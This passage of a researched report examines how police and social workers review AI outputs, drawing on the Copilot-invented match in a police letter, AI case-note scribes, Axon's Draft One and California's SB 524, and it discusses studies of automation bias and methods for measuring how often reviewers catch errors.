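The invented match therefore reached the group after its original decision. Cardoso's *Police use of AI* (2026), written for Liberty, goes too far in saying that the ban was based on intelligence hallucinated by Copilot. But the AI-derived claims about Amsterdam were in the letter six days before the decision, and Cooke thinks the letter's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The force also had genuine intelligence about likely protests and threats from local people against the visiting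 supporters.

Several reviewers could have caught the mistakes. The officer in charge of the operational plan prepared the written report, and someone at the most senior level of the force approved it. But some of its contents had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. In the Home Affairs Committee's view, the safety advisory group then failed to challenge the police's evidence enough, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

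Anyone who checked a list of past fixtures would have found within minutes that the match was invented. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, affected the force's assessment of Maccabi's supporters. That would help to explain why nobody checked. Reviewers have little reason to look up a statement that supports their view, and a chatbot may well produce such a statement in answer to a leading question.

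The signature also hid where the claim had come from. On 1 December the chief constable told MPs that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the claim had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The Home Affairs Committee accepts that he had not known Copilot was used, because its use was unauthorised and staff did not at first tell him. But others in the force knew by his second appearance, and MPs criticised him for not finding out.

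Police made comparable mistakes without any known help from software, and such mistakes are equally hard to check when the original record is missing, whether a person or a program wrote the document. The written report put the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000. Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. Inspectors could not establish what the Dutch had said, because nobody recorded the call and the officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after turning them into an email.

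The inspectorate's final report recommends thorough quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment that police produce with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate also wants guidance telling members of safety advisory groups to declare any use of AI and always have a person verify its output. The declaration may prove more useful than the instruction to verify, because a reader who knows that a claim came from Copilot can at least decide to look it up. Senior officers would presumably have said they were already following the instruction to verify.

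### Transcription tools in social work

The staff in Victoria and Birmingham were using general-purpose assistants without proper controls. Many British councils have instead bought purpose-built tools that record a social worker's conversation with a client, transcribe it and turn it into a case note or an assessment. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use them in social care, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI.

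The institute published its study of these tools in February 2026. Researchers spoke to people at 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports 39 interviews with front-line social workers and senior managers, while Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports 39 social workers plus senior staff.

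Almost all the social workers described benefits. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the institute, that the tools could let them spend considerably more time with the people in their care. But the study also found inaccuracies in official documents. According to CARE, the most alarming examples were records containing false warnings that a person had thought about suicide.

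A false warning could lead an agency to intervene in a family for no reason. A summary that omits a remark about suicide might be more dangerous, and the error would be harder to discover. Interviews are also better at uncovering false warnings than omissions, since people can only describe errors that somebody noticed. The study's 39 interviews show that these errors occur, but they cannot show what share of notes contain one or how many of the errors social workers catch.

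The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers take full responsibility for what AI tools produce, but differ widely over how accurate the tools are and what having a "human in the loop" means. Two social workers might sign a note in the same way, even though one compared it with the transcript and the other only skimmed it for anything odd.

The time the tool saves depends largely on how thoroughly staff check its drafts. Take a hypothetical one-hour visit that would take 45 minutes to write up unaided. A social worker who spends five minutes reading the draft saves 40 minutes, but if she checks it by listening to the whole recording, she loses 15. If she checks only the passages about risk, the result would be somewhere between the two. Councils' own evaluations focus on efficiency and pay less attention to the people receiving care, according to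 Government Technology. The tool whose output staff check least may therefore score best.

Even a careful reader would miss some distortions. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes research in which Gemma, a Google language model, played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. A social worker who reads one woman's summary may find nothing false in it, because this bias, like bias in facial recognition, shows up only when someone compares many cases. The finding concerns one model, so a council would need to test the tool it uses.

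### How accurate is accurate enough?

Police forces face the same measurement problem. In November 2025 the research project PROBabLE Futures held a workshop with the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council on how to evaluate language models for policing. Participants tried out systems for four tasks: translating audio from a suspect's phone, transcribing an interview with a vulnerable victim, summarising body-camera video, and summarising a case file for an officer taking over an investigation.

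Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Don’t Let AI Do the Policing*, report the participants' doubts about standard accuracy scores. The usual one for transcripts is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words left out + words wrongly added) / words actually spoken

Ogbonna and colleagues want evaluators to give more weight to transcription errors that could affect an investigation or a trial, and to have experts examine what the errors are, because an error rate counts every wrong word equally. In a 1,000-word interview, a transcript that harmlessly leaves out 50 "ums" has an error rate of 5%, while one whose only error is turning "I did not hit him" into "I did hit him" has a rate of 0.1%.

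Summaries are harder to score because experienced officers may disagree about what belongs in one. Participants preferred bullet points with time stamps to a polished narrative. Time stamps show officers where in the video to check a statement, and a narrative can add connections that the video does not show. Neither format shows what the summary left out, although a long gap between time stamps might hint at an omission.

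Ogbonna and colleagues also warn against treating saved time as proof of success, since officers may work faster because they accept drafts uncritically. They recommend measuring whether officers exercise the "final say". These conclusions are sensible, but they come from a workshop with a day and a half of discussion and testing, which produced no figures on how often errors were caught in any of the four tasks.

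### Draft One and the missing first draft

The best-known product for writing police reports in the United States is Draft One, launched in 2024 by Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer must complete or delete bracketed prompts for missing details, edit the text and confirm that it is accurate before submitting it. Axon has also offered agencies a setting that inserts an obvious error for the officer to remove. Finding this error shows that the officer has looked at the text, but plausible errors are much harder to spot.

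Draft One works from sound, so it has no access to anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned. If a man silently put his hands up, the draft will omit this unless the officer adds it. The omission could matter a great deal if the report is later used to justify force.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of whether AI assistance helps police write reports faster. The trial involved 85 patrol officers in one American police department and found no significant difference in writing time across 755 reports. The officers may have spent the time they saved on checking the drafts, or the drafts may have needed a lot of work. The trial measured speed, so it cannot show whether the reports became more accurate.

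A department could not easily have found this out from its own files either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that Draft One did not keep the original draft once the officer had copied the text into a report. Axon said it had chosen this design to spare police and prosecutors extra disclosure work. Without the original draft, an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the software, and nobody could check whether the software was at fault.

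Without the first draft, an auditor can compare a signed report with the camera footage and count the errors that remain, but cannot tell how many the officer corrected. In this invented example, two officers sign sets of reports that look equally good:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the first drafts | 20 | 5 |
| Errors corrected | 15 | 0 |
| New errors introduced | 0 | 0 |
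| Errors in the signed reports | 5 | 5 |
| Error-catching rate | 75% | 0% |

Officer A reviews poor drafts well, while Officer B may not have read the drafts at all. A department that saw only the signed reports might conclude that review worked equally well in both cases. If the software became worse, B's reports would too.

An auditor needs both the AI draft and the footage to assess an officer's review. Comparing the draft with the final report shows how much the officer changed, but that is a poor measure of the review's quality, since an officer could replace every "vehicle" with "car" and leave a false statement untouched. The auditor also has to list the important facts in the footage that the draft omitted and count how many the officer restored. This kind of audit cannot check anything that the officer saw but the camera did not record.

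California now requires police to keep the draft. Under SB 524, a state law in force since January 2026, an agency whose officers use AI to write official reports must:

- state prominently in the report that AI wrote all or part of it
- have the officer sign to verify that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true
- keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report
- keep a record of who used the AI and which video or audio it worked from

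The law also provides that a draft does not count as the officer's own statement. This protects officers who correct mistakes from being accused of changing their story, a risk that might otherwise discourage corrections.

The signature adds little by itself, since the manager in Victoria also signed. Keeping the draft with a record of the footage makes it possible to calculate how often the officer catches errors. SB 524 does not require anyone to calculate this, so an agency could store thousands of drafts without learning whether its officers correct them. Defence lawyers may be the first to compare drafts with the footage, but they will do so in contested cases, which are not a representative sample.

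Keeping the AI's draft also tells an auditor less when the person who signs the document has steered the software. Cardoso describes a detective in Derbyshire, England, who allegedly told a chatbot to maximise the effect of victims' statements and to write briefings that would ensure prosecutors authorised charges. Several rape convictions are under review as a result. If the allegations are true, the detective might not have wanted to change the drafts, because they did what he or she had asked. An auditor comparing them with the signed versions would then find few edits, and would need the instructions to the chatbot to see what had gone wrong.

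## Where review sits and what makes reviewers catch errors

An officer checking a drafted report was usually at the scene, while an operator checking a face match may have only two pictures. The table compares the information available to the reviewer in each case, along with other features of the review.

| Case | Step that needs approval | If the reviewer does nothing | Who reviews | Time available | What the reviewer may know that the system does not | Error-catching rate |
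|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School gun alerts | Telling the police | The alert goes no further | School safety staff | No fixed limit, about two minutes at Kenwood | Nothing beyond the image, though people recognise everyday objects | Unknown |
| Allegheny hotline | Departing from the high-risk or low-risk default | High risk: investigate. Low risk: do not. Others: no default | Screener, then supervisor | Typically 30 to 60 minutes | The caller's account | 43% of wrong flags caused by a software fault |
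| Colorado trial | Investigating a family | No default | Team of about five | A meeting, with 15 minutes or more for some cases | The current allegation | Does not apply, as the tool recommended nothing |
| VioGén | Setting the level of police protection | The software's level stands | Usually the officer who filled in the form | Until the woman leaves the station, then up to 72 hours for changes | Evidence the form does not cover | Unknown |
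| Airline passengers | Sending a match to the police | The match goes no further | Passenger unit staff | Up to a day or two before the flight | Sometimes other records, often nothing | Unknown |
| Live facial recognition | Stopping someone in the street | The person walks on | Operator, then officers nearby | Often seconds | Officers nearby can see the person | At most 53% in 2018–19 and 40% in 2024–25, from few cases |
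| Facial searches after a crime | Arresting someone | No arrest | Operator, then investigator | Often days | Alibis, phone records, witnesses | Unknown outside experiments |
| Platform reports of abuse images | Reporting a user, opening a file or searching a home | Some platforms report matches that nobody has viewed | Platform staff, police or a judge | No fixed limit | Occasionally, why someone took the picture | Unknown |
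| AI-drafted documents | Signing the document | The draft stays unsigned | Officer or social worker, sometimes a manager | No fixed limit | What happened at the scene or visit | Unknown |

Only two rows have an error-catching rate from real cases. Researchers could calculate Allegheny's rate because the software malfunctioned, and the figures for live facial recognition are upper limits based on a few dozen alerts.

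### Time, evidence and the next step

More time helps reviewers only if they have other information to check. A passenger unit may have a day to consider a match, but extra time adds little if the booking is its only source. An investigator with a face match has both time and other sources, but may fail to use them. With VioGén, if the interviewing officer forgets to ask a question, the answer is usually missing from both the score and the review.

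In several of these cases, the best evidence comes only from taking the step that needs approval. An identity check requires a stop, and finding out whether a child is safe may require an investigation. A reviewer who decides beforehand therefore has weaker evidence than someone who reviews the case afterwards.

An agency can narrow this gap by adding a less intrusive step. Allegheny can send someone to see whether an investigation is warranted. Police can ask a judge for permission to open one file before they ask to search a home. Detroit's officers must find independent evidence before they show a witness the matched photograph. Each of these steps can give the next reviewer evidence that the software did not have.

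### Dutch police and a mock prediction system

Better evidence is no use if reviewers always follow the software or always ignore it. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested how Dutch police officers respond to advice that fits or contradicts their professional judgement. Four local departments invited about 400 officers in 2021, and 124 took part. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing), which gave 294 responses.

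In each scenario, officers had to choose one of two places to help close off the area. A mock system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of the places. Interviews with officers had established which place they would expect to be right. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, they expected the robbers to head for the motorway in a fast car. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place and whether it gave a reason. Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

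| | Average trust without an explanation | Average trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that contradicted officers' expectations | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice that fitted officers' expectations | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it fitted their expectations, by about 0.4 points (p = 0.003). Explanations made no significant difference. Officers rated even advice that did not fit their expectations above the midpoint of the trust scale, which supports a weaker claim than Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, so a gap of 0.4 points would correspond to only about 10% higher odds. That calculation leaves out any effect on officers' choices that did not depend on trust.

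Neither place was objectively right, so the experiment cannot show whether officers who rejected the advice were catching an error or making one.

### Predictions about teachers

Selten and colleagues followed up experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, also in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert.

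In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, in which people follow advice when it suits their existing beliefs, is called *selective adherence*. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

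Selective adherence did not reappear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They ran the experiment soon after a national scandal over discriminatory software in childcare benefits, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can resist this bias, at least soon after a scandal. But the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

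### The Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether people correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict who would perform well.

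They then recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals from the same two countries. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had worked or repaid. One group decided without advice, a second had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the second group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

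Participants made little use of the advice. Even when the AI's overall grade put one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, so their behaviour fits the definition of algorithm aversion.

The AI still affected whom participants chose. Without it, they favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the generic AI, which favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

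People can reject much of a system's advice and still adopt its bias. Suppose a system changes only five choices in every hundred, nearly always in favour of men. Few individual decisions would look like deference, but the overall result would discriminate, and nobody could detect this from the override rate alone.

Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with an AI as without one. The fair AI therefore neither stopped people from favouring, say, German applicants nor helped them do so more precisely. In interviews, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. If a police force or child-protection agency has a biased policy, its reviewers are unlikely to correct it.

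In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) infers that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This is a fair reading for hiring and lending, but the study is weaker evidence about policing or child protection, where reviewers often have far more information than the six characteristics these participants saw.

### Why some people defer and others do not

Studies disagree partly about what counts as deference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people yield *more* to an algorithm than to a human expert. People who yielded too readily to both would show no automation bias on that test. In the face-comparison experiments, too, a label had the same effect whether it came from a person or a computer. A finding of no automation bias in this sense therefore doesn't rule out an officer accepting a colleague's mistaken match and arresting the wrong person.

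It also matters whether reviewers start with an opinion of their own. Police officers have views about how robbers escape, while someone recruited online to predict whether a stranger will reoffend has much less to go on. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier research in which online participants tended to rely too heavily on the algorithm, while experienced decision-makers were more likely to depart from it. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington hiring experiment in which, unlike in the Dutch results, people's choices mirrored the AI's bias.

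Experience with the software may have the opposite effect from experience of the job. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly appears in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems. The officers in their study were using a mock system for the first time. An officer who has seen a real system get the last 500 cases right might stop checking its recommendations closely.

Decision-makers may also depart from advice because they have aims the software wasn't designed to serve. American judges who receive scores predicting reoffending, for example, have to consider what punishment a defendant deserves, and might be lenient towards a 19-year-old even if youth raises the risk score. Portela and colleagues, citing research by Stevenson and Doleac, say the setting can also give decision-makers incentives not to follow the algorithm. Studies of working courts capture these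 pressures, but researchers struggle to separate the effect of the score from other changes made at the same time. They can control those changes in an experiment, but the participants' decisions don't send anyone to prison.

If reviewers do follow advice selectively, their error-catching rate depends on which errors the software makes. In this invented example, reviewers correct 70% of wrong recommendations that surprise them and 10% of those that fit their expectations:

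| 100 wrong recommendations | Surprising errors caught | Expected errors caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 surprising, 50 expected | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 surprising, 90 expected | 7 | 9 | 16 |

The same reviewers catch 40% of the errors in the first row and 16% in the second. An agency that trains software on its own past decisions may well see the second result, because the software will tend to repeat its staff's mistakes. A reviewer from outside the team might help more than another experienced colleague.

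### Explanations, warnings and training

The evidence from policing on whether explanations help reviewers spot mistakes is discouraging. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes a predictive-policing experiment in which retired police officers and members of the public saw explanations as text, pictures or both. The combined version raised the retired officers' trust in the system without improving their decisions. No version helped people trust the system only as far as it deserved. Selten and colleagues cite one earlier study in which explanations helped people find a system's mistakes and another in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong advice.

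The way software presents risk may matter more. Portela and colleagues describe an experiment in which a numerical score led to more accurate predictions than categories such as "low" and "high", although forensic clinicians preferred the categories. Professionals also disagree about where one category ends and the next begins. This is a reason to question hiding the number under Allegheny's two protocols and giving Basque judges a risk level without the answers behind it.

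Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, recommends bias-awareness training that prepares officers to question AI output regularly. Some evidence suggests that such training could help. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect subconscious bias. But in the Joint Research Centre's study, the generic AI still influenced people despite an explicit warning about it. Participants in that study asked for more practical help, with guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

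### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

If reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the software's recommendation, evaluators can tell agreement from deference. If a screener first writes "do not investigate", then sees a high score and decides to investigate, the software has probably changed her mind. If she had already written "investigate", the score did not change her decision. Such records would have given Allegheny's evaluators much more direct evidence of the software's influence than comparing different years.

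Portela and colleagues used this method in an experiment. Participants estimated whether someone released from prison would return to prison within two years for a new crime, and could revise the estimate after seeing an algorithm's prediction. The participants were 393 people recruited online, 29 students or practitioners with a background in criminology, social work or prisons, and 25 students or practitioners of data science. Participants moved their estimates towards the algorithm's, and accuracy improved slightly. The specialist groups did better than the online participants.

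The researchers used the first estimates to measure reliance, but did not test whether writing one makes people better reviewers. It might make them worse if they defend their first answer, as the Douglas County teams often did. An agency could find out by randomly choosing the cases in which reviewers see the score before making their own estimate.

Recording a judgement before seeing the software's output suits some reviews better than others. A social worker can assess an allegation without seeing a score, but an operator using facial recognition on the street sees a face only because the software has matched it. That operator could still record whether the two pictures show the same person before seeing the similarity score.

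### A second reviewer

A second reviewer adds little if both make the same mistakes. The face-comparison experiments therefore suggest that software should hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has answered.

An agency also has to decide what happens when the two disagree. Take again the two independent reviewers from the example of the EU's two-person rule, who each reject half of the wrong matches and 5% of the right ones:

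| Rule | Wrong matches stopped | Right matches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can stop the case | 75% | About 10% |
| Both must agree to stop it | 25% | 0.25% |

With the second rule, two reviewers catch half as many errors as one alone. The control room in Romford adopted a similar rule when it decided to intervene whenever opinion was split. A force that reports "two-person review" without saying how it resolves disagreements leaves out what determines whether the second reviewer protects anybody.

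### Reasons for overriding and for agreeing

Many agencies might want a written reason whenever a reviewer overrides the software. This discourages careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Some Allegheny screeners were already reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree. The EDPS adds that reviewers may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be right. Their signed explanation would then be evidence against them, while a colleague who agreed with a wrong recommendation might have written nothing.

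Asking for a reason in both cases removes this imbalance. The question should also be specific enough to produce a useful answer. A reviewer could write "I agree with the assessment" about any case, but an answer to "What evidence, other than the score, supports this decision?" gives a supervisor something to check. A reviewer who cannot name any may realise that the decision rests on the software alone.

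The evidence for this measure is indirect. Gaudeul and colleagues propose that reviewers base overrides on factors only people can judge, and that organisations check those overrides for bias. Written reasons would make such checks possible. But the experiment did not test whether writing reasons improves decisions, and it may not, because people are good at finding acceptable reasons for a choice they have already made.

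### Planted cases and feedback

Planted cases measure how well reviewers catch errors, and they can also give reviewers feedback that ordinary work does not provide. Portela and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people outperformed COMPAS, an American reoffending score. Dressel and Farid told participants after every prediction whether the person had reoffended. In a later study without this feedback, people working unaided did worse than the algorithm.

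This supports telling reviewers promptly how they did on a planted case, especially because daily practice alone had not made passport officers better than students at comparing faces.

A few planted errors give only a rough measure of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. A reviewer who handles 60 flags a day, 2% of them planted, would need about 83 working days to see 100 planted errors. An agency could therefore assess a whole team fairly quickly, but should wait longer before judging an individual reviewer.

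Nobody can plant a test case whose correct answer is certain when the forecast is about a child or a violent partner. An agency could instead run a training exercise that puts deliberately miscalculated scores on old cases. This would repeat Allegheny's accident without putting a family at risk, but it too would test only whether staff notice calculation errors.

### Audits of samples

An audit re-examines real decisions, so it avoids the artificiality of planted cases. It has to include cases where the reviewer accepted the software's recommendation as well as cases where the reviewer overrode it, because wrongly accepted recommendations appear only in the first group. The auditor should also decide each case before seeing what the reviewer did.

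A small audit can easily miss serious mistakes. Suppose a police force runs 5,000 facial recognition searches a year and audits 1% of them, or 50. If reviewers made a serious mistake in 2% of all searches, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the sample contained none. The force could improve its chances of finding the most harmful mistakes by sampling more heavily from cases that led to an arrest.

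Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argues that if tests show human oversight failing to prevent harm or making it worse, nobody should rely on it. This is close to Green's demand that agencies justify the oversight before they adopt the tool. An agency whose reviewers fail the test may have to stop using the software for that purpose, because it can't simply remove the reviewers and let the software decide.

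### Seven minutes a flag

All these measures take time from the work they are meant to improve. Suppose ten reviewers each have 420 minutes a day, or 4,200 in total. They can spend seven minutes on each of 600 flags, but only three and a half if the number of flags doubles to 1,200. The table shows the effect of adding a second reviewer and one minute of writing to every review.

| Flags a day | Reviewers per flag | Minutes spent writing reasons | Minutes left for each reviewer to examine the flag |
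|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 600 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

The procedure in the last row looks the most thorough on paper, with two people and two written reasons for every decision, but each person has only 45 seconds to look at the evidence. Even the seven minutes in the first row are available only if nobody takes a break, phones a witness or gets a difficult case.

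If a proper check takes seven minutes, 1,200 flags need 20 reviewers. With ten, either 600 flags go unchecked or all 1,200 get half the time they need. The default action for those flags then determines whether the agency misses real dangers or acts on flags that nobody has properly examined.

An agency that cannot hire more reviewers could raise the software's threshold so that it flags fewer cases, but it would then miss some that were correctly flagged before. Or it could divide reviewers' time unevenly. Spending two minutes on each of 900 simple cases would use 1,800 minutes and leave eight minutes for each of 300 difficult ones. But somebody has to decide which cases are simple. If the software sorts them by its own confidence, reviewers will spend the least time on its high-confidence mistakes.

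An agency can measure how many minutes a reviewer needs. It could plant the same kinds of error on quiet and busy days and compare the share that reviewers catch. If that share falls sharply above, say, 800 flags a day, managers would know when to call in more staff or hold cases over. They could hold over a document awaiting a signature, but not a face flagged in a crowd.
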